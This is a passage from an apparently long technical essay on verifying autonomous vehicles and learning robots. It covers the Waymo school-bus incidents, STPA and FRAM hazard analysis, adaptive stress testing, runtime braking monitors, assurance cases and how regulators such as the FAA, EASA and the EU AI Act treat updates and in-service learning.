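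A wrong message of this kind reached a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident. The empty car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. It hit nobody. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered.

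The car had combined two questions into one, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. *When Stopping Fails* argues that companies must give remote guidance in a form that a car can interpret unambiguously. An analyst would also want to know why the car accepted the answer. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies that the office questioned in 2026 said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car often asks for help because it cannot interpret the scene, so it may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

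A car can also act before its remote centre answers. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a crash in which a Cruise robotaxi alerted its remote centre but began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging a pedestrian trapped underneath.

### How two working functions caused a fault

The filing for Waymo's earlier recall over school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the cause. The software had a feature that kept the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking a stopped school bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

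Each function could have passed when tested separately. In an STPA, the analyst would consider when it is unsafe to keep driving and what could cause the software to do so. One such cause is the software wrongly inferring that the car is blocking the bus. This is easy to see in hindsight, but nobody knows whether an analyst would have thought of it in August.

Waymo validated a correction and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. A year later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had said the correction was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes. The Austin incident shows one way such a correction can fall short. The update stopped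 the software from prioritizing getting out of the way, but an assistant's wrong answer can still lead to the same dangerous action.

### What the diagram leaves out

An analyst can find only the hazards that the control structure diagram allows for. Yang, Di and colleagues say that finding a suitable control structure is a key challenge in applying STPA to automated driving. Drawing one is especially hard if a single trained network does most of the driving. *UniSTPA* notes that earlier studies focused on particular modules of conventional systems.

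A diagram with one car and one assistant would also miss what happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut and disrupted communications left Waymo cars standing at several intersections. *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) includes a second diagram, in which many cars and many assistants share a wireless network. The paper's accident scenarios include overloaded assistants, slow communications and immobilised cars. It also counts timid driving as an unsafe control action, and lists congestion and blocked emergency vehicles among the losses to prevent.

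Suppose a company has 600 cars and 20 assistants, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car normally asks for help once an hour, 10 requests arrive per minute. If dark traffic lights make every car ask once every five minutes, 120 arrive per minute and the queue grows by 80 a minute, even though each car is behaving as it did when engineers tested it alone.

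The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* argues that STPA suits static, single systems but can't deal with emergent behaviour among connected ones. The fleet diagram partly answers this criticism, although the analyst still has to think of including the whole fleet. STPA also assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so it can't show which are most likely.

### Ordinary variation and outside pressures

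The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which starts from normal work instead of unsafe commands. The analyst lists what people and machines do, how much each activity normally varies, and how each affects the others. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) explains that normal variations can combine to produce unexpected and unwanted results.

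For example, a remote assistant may usually take between two and eight seconds to answer, and a bus driver may turn on the red lights between three and ten seconds after the car asks. If the assistant looks at once but takes eight seconds to reply, and the lights come on after five, the car receives permission that is already three seconds out of date, even though both people acted within their normal range. Network delay probably matters less, because Waymo told Markey's office that its one-way delay averaged 0.15 seconds for assistants in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad.

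In *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety*, Grabbe (2024) used FRAM to compare how human drivers and automated cars overtake, looking for patterns that lead to accidents or avoid them. Grabbe considers the approach essential for assessing automated driving, but describes the work as a small-scale foundation and leaves large-scale industrial use to later research.

*Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) also examines the organisations around the machine. Its framework traces the causes and consequences of complexity through the layers of technology and its users, management, and governance. The paper applies this framework to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and restarted its prediction of the person's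 path each time. It determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was unavoidable, but the designers had suppressed braking in such cases to prevent false alarms and relied on the safety driver, who was watching a phone. At the management layer, Uber had assessed the risks inadequately and supervised its drivers poorly. At the governance layer, Arizona's oversight of the testing was ineffective.

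The framework can explain an accident afterwards, as in that analysis, but it is more useful for finding a problem before anyone is hurt. Burton and colleagues used it this way for automated lane keeping on British motorways. Vehicles must leave a lane marked with a red X, but the regulations for lane-keeping systems did not require a car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore pass every test the regulations required and still be unable to obey the sign. Burton and colleagues found this conflict by comparing the two sets of rules. They acknowledge that the framework shows only the broadest dependencies, and recommend STPA and FRAM for detailed analysis.

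### Training a program to cause a failure

In adaptive stress testing, a computer program does the searching. The tester provides a simulator containing the system, and a model of the disturbances it may meet, such as wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. The program chooses disturbances step by step and learns from the results. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define its goal as finding the most likely path that ends in a failure:

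$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad s_T\in E$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation and $E$ is the set of failures. Adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities. The program receives $\log p$ as a reward at each step and a bonus if the run ends in a failure. If the run ends without one, the program receives a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing. This lets the program learn from near misses long before it causes its first failure.

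Suppose the delivery robot can hit someone in two ways. Its detector may miss the person three times in a row, with a 10 per cent chance each time, or a pedestrian may step out half a metre in front of it, with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Ignoring the ordinary steps, the first path scores 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9, which is higher than the second path's ln 0.0001 = −9.2, so the program should return the missed detections. The scoring also discourages the reckless manoeuvres that cause many unfair test crashes, although even a likely crash may be unavoidable.

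Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system for preventing collisions between aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They had only the compiled software, so the search program could not see or set the software's internal state. Instead, the program chose the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. Because the same sequence of seeds always produced the same encounter, the program could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation, and engineers could replay any failure. The team looked for the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft and reported them to the developers.

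In 2018, Mark Koren and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. The disturbances can also be changes to camera images, as in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). Detailed simulators are slow, so *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) proposes finding a failure in a simple simulator, then adapting it to the detailed one.

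The most likely path may not be the greatest risk. A path with a chance of 1 in 1,000 ranks above fifty different paths with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, but together the fifty are five times as likely. The ranking also depends on the tester's probabilities, which may be guesses.

### Estimating the crash rate

A program that causes accidents can also help estimate how often they would happen in normal traffic. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published such a method, dense reinforcement learning, in *Nature* in 2023. Most recorded driving is uneventful and teaches a program little about crashes, so the team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The simulated vehicles around the test car learned from this data when to make a dangerous move, and otherwise drove like ordinary traffic.

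The tester then has to correct for the extra danger. If run $i$ has probability $p_i$ in ordinary traffic and $q_i$ in the test, the estimated crash rate over $N$ runs is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in 1 of 10 test runs. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 test runs produce 200 such crashes, the estimated rate is 1 in 50,000.

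Feng and colleagues reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. If the same speed-up applied to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, 2,750 to 275,000 miles would be enough. But the correction removes only the bias that the dangerous manoeuvres introduce. If the model of ordinary traffic contains no school buses, no number of runs will reveal a fault in how the car responds to them.

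### Looking for emergence with a designed experiment

In a designed experiment, a typical reductionist procedure, testers set several conditions at chosen levels and estimate the effect of each. In the 2025 paper *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues used designed experiments to look for emergent behaviour in an uncrewed boat. The tests ran in a simulator belonging to the Norwegian company Kongsberg, where the boat had to find a vessel in distress.

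The team began with twelve conditions and settings at two levels each, and ran only 16 of the 4,096 possible combinations. With the help of experts, it then concentrated on six conditions, including wind, visibility and the position of the vessel, and tested five levels of each. The boat failed in one of 25 runs with a low-resolution camera and in seven of 25 with a high-resolution one. The team then ran more tests around suspicious combinations. Near one of these, the boat with the high-resolution camera failed in six of eight runs.

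The whole study took 259 tests, whereas trying every combination at each stage would have taken 52,315. Haugen and colleagues say that changing one condition at a time from the ideal settings would have found none of the failures. When the team ran all 64 combinations around the same point, it found 40 failing ones, including some that the smaller design had missed. The results also showed effects that depended on several conditions together, which the team had expected to be insignificant.

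Screening can also eliminate a condition that matters. Suppose a boat fails only when exactly one of two settings is high. Half the runs will fail whether a given setting is high or low, so a tester who looks at each setting separately will conclude that neither has any effect.

One of the paper's probabilities is doubtful. With the low-resolution camera, the team found a combination of conditions at which the boat failed. It also failed in every test 0.08 per cent of each range away from that point, but in none 0.16 per cent away. The paper concludes that failures have a probability of 0.8 to 1.6 per cent in the surrounding region, which extends 10 per cent each way. But those figures compare the width of the failing pocket with the width of the region along only one condition. If the pocket is equally narrow in all six conditions, it fills at most 0.016<sup>6</sup> of the region, or about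 one part in 60 billion. If it were the only such pocket, a few dozen tests would almost never hit it. So there may be many such pockets, this one may be much longer in a direction that the team didn't test, or the simulator may have a fault at that point.

Haugen and colleagues define harmful emergent behaviour as a failure that is not intuitive, which is looser than the usual definition. Once they understood one surprise, they no longer classified it as the same kind of emergence. Their method is therefore good at finding unexpected combinations, whether or not these are emergent in the stricter sense. They recommend it mainly for systems that are not safety-critical. The simulated boat gave the same results when they repeated the tests, so the study provides no evidence about adaptation.

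### Simulators that learn from recordings

These searches usually take place in a simulator, so their results depend on how accurately it imitates the world. In older driving simulators, programmers write the rules for the other vehicles. Newer ones learn from recordings, and some also generate what the car's sensors would detect. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve published in March 2025, generates video from several cameras at once. Users can specify the weather, the car's movements and the positions of other vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both camera images and laser distance measurements. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant, which its cars would hardly ever meet on the road.

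Realistic pictures don't guarantee realistic behaviour, so researchers check the two separately. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023, each program is given about a second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers compare the speeds, distances, collisions and departures from the road in these versions with those in the recording. A program scores well if it gives a high probability to what happened. This checks ordinary traffic reasonably well, but behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 scenes hardly affects the score.

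Engineers can also run the same test in simulation and in reality. In 2025 the self-driving truck company Waabi compared how its software drove in each, and reported that its simulator was 99.7 per cent realistic. An error of 0.3 per cent amounts to 9 centimetres in 30 metres, which is accurate enough for many tests. Waabi's figure applies only to the kinds of driving it compared, and nobody can safely make such a comparison for a serious crash in real traffic.

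Inaccuracies in the simulator matter more when a search program is used, because the program looks for unusual situations, for which a learned simulator has the fewest recordings. A crash that the program finds may therefore come from an error in the simulated world.

### Doyle's catch

In 2010 the control engineers John Doyle and David Alderson described a more general problem, which the safety researcher David Woods later called Doyle's catch. Modern simulators and prototyping tools let engineers make almost any system work under sufficiently ideal conditions. Making it work reliably in the real world takes far more effort, because a demonstration under ideal conditions leaves out many of the things that can go wrong. This problem is separate from adaptation, since it affects even machines that never change.

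Engineers can make the simulated conditions less ideal by varying friction, delays and sensor errors, as the walking robot's developers did when training it. They can also measure the gap between simulation and reality with paired tests. A third option is to use simulation mainly to find failures, and then reproduce each one on a test track. A failure that also happens on the track is real, even if the simulator is inaccurate in other ways. But this doesn't help a company that wants to use a simulation that found no failures as evidence of safety.

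Waymo's record supports both sides. The cars' low rate of injury crashes shows that the company built a system that works on real streets despite the gap. But Waymo validated its correction for school buses before installing it, yet the cars kept passing them, and the regulator is now investigating why.

### Whether the findings apply to the next version

A search of Waymo's July 2025 software could not have found the school-bus fault, because the fault first appeared in the August release. Lee and colleagues offer a differential version of their method for testing such updates. It runs the old and new systems in parallel and looks for the most likely path on which the new one fails but the old one does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. Comparing Waymo's July and August releases this way, in a simulator that included stopped school buses, might have revealed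 the fault before the August release reached the road.

Such a comparison would give assessors some evidence for $\varphi$, their confidence that an update is no worse than the previous version. The comparison alone can't determine the value of $\varphi$, because a search that finds no failures doesn't show how many it missed. Old failures are still useful tests for each new version, but developers may fix those particular cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

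The scenarios from an STPA can remain valid through many updates, as long as the same people and programs exchange the same commands. But Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-Autonomy Teams* that new software may alter remote operators' tasks and the information they need. The company would then have to revise the diagram as well as the tests.

For a robot that learns in service, testers could extend the search to the robot's experiences. The program would choose the order of wet and dry days, and of crowded and empty streets, instead of gusts of wind or missed detections. It would let a copy of the robot learn from these experiences and then test the copy. The search would look for the most likely history that leaves the robot unsafe. It would be much slower, because each step would include a period of learning, but testers would not have to guess which history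 the robot will have.

The probabilities can also change while the robot stays the same. In the delivery robot example, three missed detections were ten times as likely as a pedestrian stepping out in front of it. If people learn that the robot always gives way, the chance that someone steps out might rise from 1 in 10,000 in March to 1 in 100 by June. A pedestrian stepping out would then be the more likely path to a collision. Repeating the search would take only computer time, but someone would first have to watch the street to estimate the new probability.

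## Limits on adaptation and checks in service

Engineers don't have to predict how a machine will adapt if they can limit what it is able to do, whatever it learns. These limits depend on a few fixed parts, which controlled tests can check. Engineers can also keep testing the machine throughout its service to find changes they didn't predict, but this depends on noticing a change before it hurts anyone.

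### A braking limit that does not depend on the planner

Consider a larger delivery robot that drives on the road at 15 metres per second. Its planner, the program that chooses its path and speed, goes on learning, so nobody can say what it will do in June. The engineers therefore add a small program that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. It takes over the brakes when that distance falls to

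$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b} + vt$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $b$ is the deceleration and $t$ is the delay before the brakes act. With $b = 5$ metres per second squared and $t = 0.5$ seconds, the limit is 22.5 + 7.5 = 30 metres. The formula does not include the planner's weights, so the limit is the same whether learning has made the planner more or less cautious.

This is runtime assurance, and engineers call its usual form the Simplex architecture. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe its parts: the learned controller, a monitor, a simple, verified safe controller, and a mechanism that switches between the two controllers. The safe controller only has to keep the robot safe, for instance by braking or, for a drone, hovering, and doesn't need to be able to do the robot's job. Shielding is a milder mechanism that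 rejects or changes individual commands and otherwise leaves the planner in control.

The evidence for the limit comes from reductionist tests. Engineers measure the braking on a track, the delay on a bench and the error of the distance sensor at 30 metres, then combine the results using the formula. The first section used the same kind of calculation for the pavement robot, but an update to the detector made the result wrong. The limit stays valid for longer because the parts it relies on stay the same while the planner changes.

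### What the limit takes for granted

On ice, $b$ might be only 2 metres per second squared, and the limit should be 56.25 + 7.5, or about 64 metres. A monitor still set to 30 metres leaves 22.5 metres for braking after the delay, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 11.6 metres per second. Every part has worked as the engineers verified it, but the assumption about grip was false. The engineers could have the robot estimate the grip and lengthen the limit, although they would then have to verify the estimate too. They could also cap the speed in freezing weather. At 10 metres per second, the robot needs exactly 30 metres to stop on ice.

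The planner can still affect the outcome during the delay, because the term $vt$ assumes that the speed stays constant until the brakes act. A planner that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that half second brings the robot to 16 metres per second, and it then needs 33.4 metres on a dry road. The guarantee covers every planner only if the engineers also limit acceleration near the boundary or calculate the distance for the strongest acceleration the motors can produce.

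The limit cannot prevent some dangers. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the robot is already too close when the monitor first detects them. Sudden braking may also cause a rear-end crash. A monitor that checks only distance would not have stopped Waymo's cars from driving round school buses, because the cars usually had a clear path.

Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers can't monitor every property they want to. Some depend on physical conditions that no sensor measures, and others take too long to calculate while the machine is moving. Engineers may also have to set a threshold from test results, such as how uncertain the detector's output can be before the robot slows down. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is not a formal guarantee.

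Even a good monitor will miss some dangers, so the planner's behaviour still matters. Suppose the monitor fails to respond to one dangerous approach in 1,000. If the planner makes one such approach a day, the robot will have a collision about every 2.7 years. If learning raises the rate to fifty a day, the robot will have a collision about every 20 days. Operators should therefore count how often the monitor steps in.

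Tate and colleagues give an example from the Boeing 787 in which nobody did this. Developers took a test that checked whether packets of transponder data were correctly aligned and built it into the software's error handling. They set no standard for the new routine and did not monitor it during testing, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

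### Limiting how fast a machine can change

Engineers can also limit how fast a system adapts, to suit the interval between tests. The pavement robot from the first section stops in 0.9 metres, and its specification allows 1.2, which leaves a margin of 30 centimetres. If each delivery can move its braking point by at most half a centimetre, a day of forty deliveries can move it by at most 20 centimetres. A nightly test will therefore detect a harmful drift before it uses up the margin, without anyone having to predict what the robot will learn that day.

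The test result also determines when the next test is due. If the robot now stops in 1.05 metres, half the margin has gone, and the robot could use up the rest in thirty deliveries. The operator must either test again before then or restore the old setting.

This works for a quantity such as a braking point, where a small change in the setting causes a small change in behaviour. It is much less reliable for a network, because small changes to thousands of weights can completely change its response to a particular image. For networks, it is safer to learn in rounds, as Physical Intelligence did, and test each frozen version before using it.

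### Testing after release

Companies often install an update on a few machines first. For example, a fleet might have 1,000 pavement robots that each travel 20 kilometres a day, with a safety monitor that steps in once every 100 kilometres. If ten robots use the new software for a week, they cover 1,400 kilometres, and the monitor should step in about 14 times if the update leaves the rate unchanged, or 28 times if it doubles the rate. If the company withdraws the update after 22 or more interventions, it will withdraw one that doubles the rate about 90 per cent of the time and a harmless one about 3 per cent of the time.

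Collisions are too rare for such a test. If the old software has one every 100,000 kilometres and the update doubles the rate, ten robots will almost certainly have none in the week. Even the whole fleet would have about three a week instead of one or two, which could easily be bad luck. A staged release still limits the harm, because ten robots running a dangerous version encounter only a hundredth as many people as the whole fleet would. But the company has to rely on more frequent events to decide whether to continue the release.

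Engineers call such measures safety indicators. The American standard UL 4600, which covers the safety of autonomous products, links each indicator to a particular claim about the system, so that a bad reading casts doubt on that claim. An indicator can improve even when the system has not become safer. If an update makes the monitor less sensitive, the monitor will step in less often while the robot becomes more dangerous. The company should therefore keep the monitor fixed while it compares planners.

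A company can also run new software in shadow mode, where the new version receives live sensor data and makes decisions while the old version drives. Engineers can collect thousands of disagreements between the two versions this way without the new one putting anyone at risk. However, people in the street respond only to the old version. If the new version would have braked two seconds earlier, the recording doesn't show how a pedestrian would have reacted or what would have happened afterwards.

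Regression tests are old tests that engineers repeat after a change to check that nothing has got worse. They are easy to run after an update with a known date. For a robot that learns, Tate and colleagues suggest repeating them at regular intervals, after particular events, or both. Running every test each time soon takes a lot of resources, so engineers look for ways to repeat only the relevant ones.

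Engineers can write down what each part of a system must do for the others, in an agreement called a contract. Zheng and colleagues argue that developers may not have to verify a whole system again after replacing a learned part, provided they can show that the new part still meets the old contract. Suppose the engineers had written a contract requiring the flickering detector from the section on fixed rules to report an obstacle for at least half a second. The June version would have failed a short test of that requirement, and they would not have installed it. This method protects only against changes that affect a written requirement.

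In 2018 Hussein Abbass, John Harvey and Kate Yaxley proposed that machines called watchdog agents do most of such testing and continue it throughout an autonomous system's life. The tests would be modelled on those used to study animal behaviour. Because a researcher can't ask a dog what it has learned, they present it with a situation, watch its response and can repeat the test months later. People would direct a swarm of watchdogs much as a shepherd directs sheepdogs.

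A watchdog might roll a dummy into the delivery robot's path on a quiet street every week. A robot that learns from every encounter would also learn from the dummy, and might become good at stopping for dummies in particular. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards. The watchdogs also need testing, especially if they learn. The proposal describes an architecture, so it doesn't show how well such a swarm of watchdogs would find faults.

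### Keeping the safety argument up to date

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the pavement robot, the main claim might be that it stops within 1.2 metres of detecting a person. That claim depends on claims about the detector's delay and the brakes, which in turn depend on test results. The June update to the detector makes the evidence about its delay out of date, so the main claim is no longer fully supported. In a case with hundreds of claims, people who trace such effects by hand can easily miss one.

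*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to automate some of this work. Labels link each claim to its evidence, to a monitor on the working robot and to an estimate of the cost of new evidence. A claim is reopened if a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, or if confidence in the claim drops below a set level such as 0.95. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and begin with those that are cheap to check or critical for safety.

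Their example is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A safety program sits between the navigation software and the motors. If the radiation passes a first threshold, the robot slows down and ignores its operator's commands. If it passes a second, the robot stops and stays there until someone fetches it. The team modelled this design in two tools. One checked every possible sequence of events and showed, for example, that the safety program never gets stuck. The other calculated the probabilities of events such as the battery running out.

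The team also built a plug-in for the second tool. When an engineer saves a changed requirement, the plug-in reruns the calculations and rewrites the corresponding part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to link the results from the first tool and add the labels by hand. The team built only the design stage, so the demonstration used models of a robot with fixed rules. The team left the monitors, the handling of updates and the extension to parts that learn for future work.

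Automatic updating also preserves mistakes in the requirements. One requirement in the paper is that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode. The formula given for it is

$$P \ge 1\ [\,F\,(\text{rad} = 1 \wedge \text{sw} = 1)\,]$$

where $F$ means "at some point", rad = 1 is a warning and sw = 1 is the cautious mode. This requires only that the two coincide at least once on every mission. A robot that responded to the first warning and ignored all later ones would satisfy it, while a robot that never met a warning would fail. A separate check with the first tool does cover the response to every reading, so the error may do no harm here. But a plug-in that reruns the formula after each change will put the same misleading claim into every new version of the case.

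### A ship that adapts within a calculated limit

Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) go further in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, with a method that changes the controller during operation and calculates whether the new version meets a safety requirement. The method addresses conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. They demonstrate it on a simplified computer model of an autonomous ship among two types of crewed vessel.

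The method divides the ship's surroundings into situations, such as "no vessels of type A, few of type B, collision possible soon". Earlier tests supply the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. During the voyage, the software updates these probabilities from what it observes and recalculates the risk. If the risk is too high, the software removes the worst situation from the set in which the ship may continue. It then recalculates the risk and repeats the process until the risk meets the requirement or it has removed as many situations as the designers allow.

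Vázquez and colleagues randomly changed the probabilities in 20 variants, all of which broke at least one requirement under a fixed controller. The adaptation restored compliance in 14. But the requirements were very loose. The probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations had to be below 95 per cent, and the probability of having too little time to react below 99 per cent. A ship with a 5.8 per cent chance of a near-collision in every situation would just meet the first requirement. In one of the successful variants, a near-collision was practically certain before the adaptation and guaranteed only to be less than 95 per cent likely afterwards.

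The calculation also assumes that a ship entering a removed situation stays there and nothing more happens, which in the example represents an emergency stop. Part of the reduction in risk therefore comes from assuming that the stop is safe, which may be false for a heavy ship with another vessel close behind. As with the braking robot, a guarantee about an adaptive controller depends on the safety of its fallback.

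The experiment shows that software can repeat such a calculation during operation, at least for a small model, but it doesn't yet establish that a real ship would be safe.

### How authorities deal with change

Regulators have made more progress with updates than with machines that learn in service. The table compares five documents: the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the American aviation regulator; a concept paper from EASA, its European counterpart; the EU's AI Act; the UN regulation on vehicle software updates; and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

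| Document | Legal force | New version from the developer | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | A plan for developing methods | Needs its own safety assurance | Left to research |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02, 2024 | Guidance ahead of formal rules | Covered if the model is frozen at approval | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Law, with duties that begin in stages | Needs a new assessment if the change is substantial | Needs none for changes fixed in advance |
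| UN Regulation No. 156, 2021 | Binding where countries apply it | The manufacturer checks whether it affects the approval | No separate procedure |
| Department of Defense guidebook, 2025 | Advice | Continuous testing | Testers evaluate the ability to adapt |

The FAA reasons that an authority can check each version of a frozen system, but a system that learns in flight changes too often for that. Safety assurance would have to cover the learning process or come from safeguards in the operating environment. The roadmap mentions active monitoring and repeated certification as possibilities, and notes that new regulations may be necessary. Even for frozen systems, the work of assuring each version limits how often a company can update them.

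The FAA distinguishes systems by whether the AI itself changes in service, but a machine can adapt without such a change. The walking robot LocoFormer adapts after falls even though its weights are frozen, and it would probably count as a learned system under the FAA's definition. An authority that checked it only with short tests, clearing its memory before each one, would miss the adaptation.

In November 2025, EASA moved closer to binding rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*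 (2025) reports that the agency also wants to encourage controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas.

In 2026 the agency released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft (EASA, 2026) extends the scope to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and to systems that operate under remote supervision or with nobody present. It doesn't necessarily cover learning in service, because developers can train a system by reinforcement and then freeze it. mefby's personal essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes the paper's aim as bounding the uncertainty about such systems, since nobody can check every behaviour.

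The AI Act comes closest to permitting learning in service. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider set in advance and described at the first assessment don't count as substantial. For example, a provider could declare that a robot's braking point will stay between 0.8 and 1.2 metres from a person. The assessor could then test the robot at both ends of that range and at points in between. A provider would find it much harder to describe in advance how a network's behaviour may change if learning can alter all its weights.

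Article 43(4) doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own safety laws. Those laws must take account of the Act's main requirements. One of these, in Article 15, is to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs become its future inputs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, to as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

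For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to have a system for managing software updates and to check whether each one affects an approved function. The procedure assumes that the manufacturer sends out the update, so it doesn't fit a car that changes its own settings. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving and sent it for a vote in June. The draft combines an audit of the company's safety management with a safety case, tests and monitoring in service. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards, as it did with Waymo's recalls.

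The Pentagon's guidebook gives the most detailed advice on learning in service, which it calls dynamic learning. It describes test results for a system that learns this way as "only a snapshot". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but the vehicle may now avoid brown fields that it needs to cross. Testers should find out whether the lesson was appropriate and how it affects the mission on other terrain.

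The guidebook also warns that a system may forget how to handle rare but important situations if its daily work doesn't include them. It lists nine methods that can help, including runtime assurance, assurance cases and testing after acceptance. Unlike the civil authorities, it counts the failure to use learning as a risk, because an enemy may exploit a machine that always reacts the same way. Outdated or excessive tests could delay a useful system. The guidebook is not a directive, however, and it doesn't set the level of evidence needed to accept a learning system.

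### Licensing a machine step by step

In 2016, Tate and colleagues proposed setting such a level for each task, and compared the process to licensing drivers. A car licence doesn't cover buses or motorcycles, and the examiner grants it on adequate evidence, without proof that the driver will never crash. An autonomous system would likewise receive a licence for specified missions, surroundings and plan of operation.

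One example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Wind pushes it off course and makes its speed estimates less accurate, which matters most near trees and power lines. The drone might first receive a licence for light winds over flat ground. Later licences could allow either stronger winds or obstacles, and the last would allow both. Flights under each licence would add to the evidence for the next.

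Each licence would rest on a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects them. The evidence could include proofs about the software, test results and the record of earlier flights. For decisions that have no known correct answer, Tate and colleagues suggest judging the outcome. For example, it is easy to see that a vehicle has got stuck in rough country, even though the best path may be hard to identify.

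A system that learns would have to renew its licence. The new licence might be wider or narrower, and if narrower, the operator might be able to restore the original software. If a monitor detected that the system's decisions increasingly differed from the desired ones, the authority could recall that unit. The licence would then depend on current evidence, and nobody would have to predict what the system will learn.

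Repeating the tests after each change could take a long time. As in the school bus example, showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take 299 flights in a row without a failure. At ten flights a day, that is about a month for one licence and four months for all four in the drone example. A monthly update that invalidated the earlier flights would arrive just as the drone earned its first licence. Tate and colleagues acknowledge that each design change would require a "double effort", first to make the change and then to license the result. They hope that engineers will learn to reuse evidence about unchanged parts, but they found little theory on how to do this.

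Learning makes the problem worse because drones that learn separately soon differ from one another. Ten identical drones could together complete the 299 flights in three days, but ten drones with different experiences might each need to complete most of those flights alone. An operator could avoid this by sharing one set of weights across the fleet and changing it only between licences, but the drones would then no longer learn in service.

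A slow process can also lead to avoidable deaths if the machine is safer than the people it would replace. Waymo's record of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes suggests how much a year's delay might matter for a system that good. But a system applying for its first licence doesn't yet have such a record. And 299 flights without a failure don't rule out a failure rate just under 1 per cent, which would mean almost ten failures a day in a fleet that makes 1,000 daily flights.

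People near the early flights would bear that risk, often without having agreed to it. The first licences therefore have to be limited to places where a failure would do little harm. The FAA similarly suggests gaining experience with small drones and experimental aircraft before using AI in passenger flights. This protects the public better, but flights over flat, empty country may provide little evidence about how a system will behave over a town, so each wider licence brings back some of the risk.

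Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that methods were not yet good enough to support fielding autonomous systems that learn. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook includes a related method, task-based certification, but does not list it among the nine it recommends for dynamic learning.
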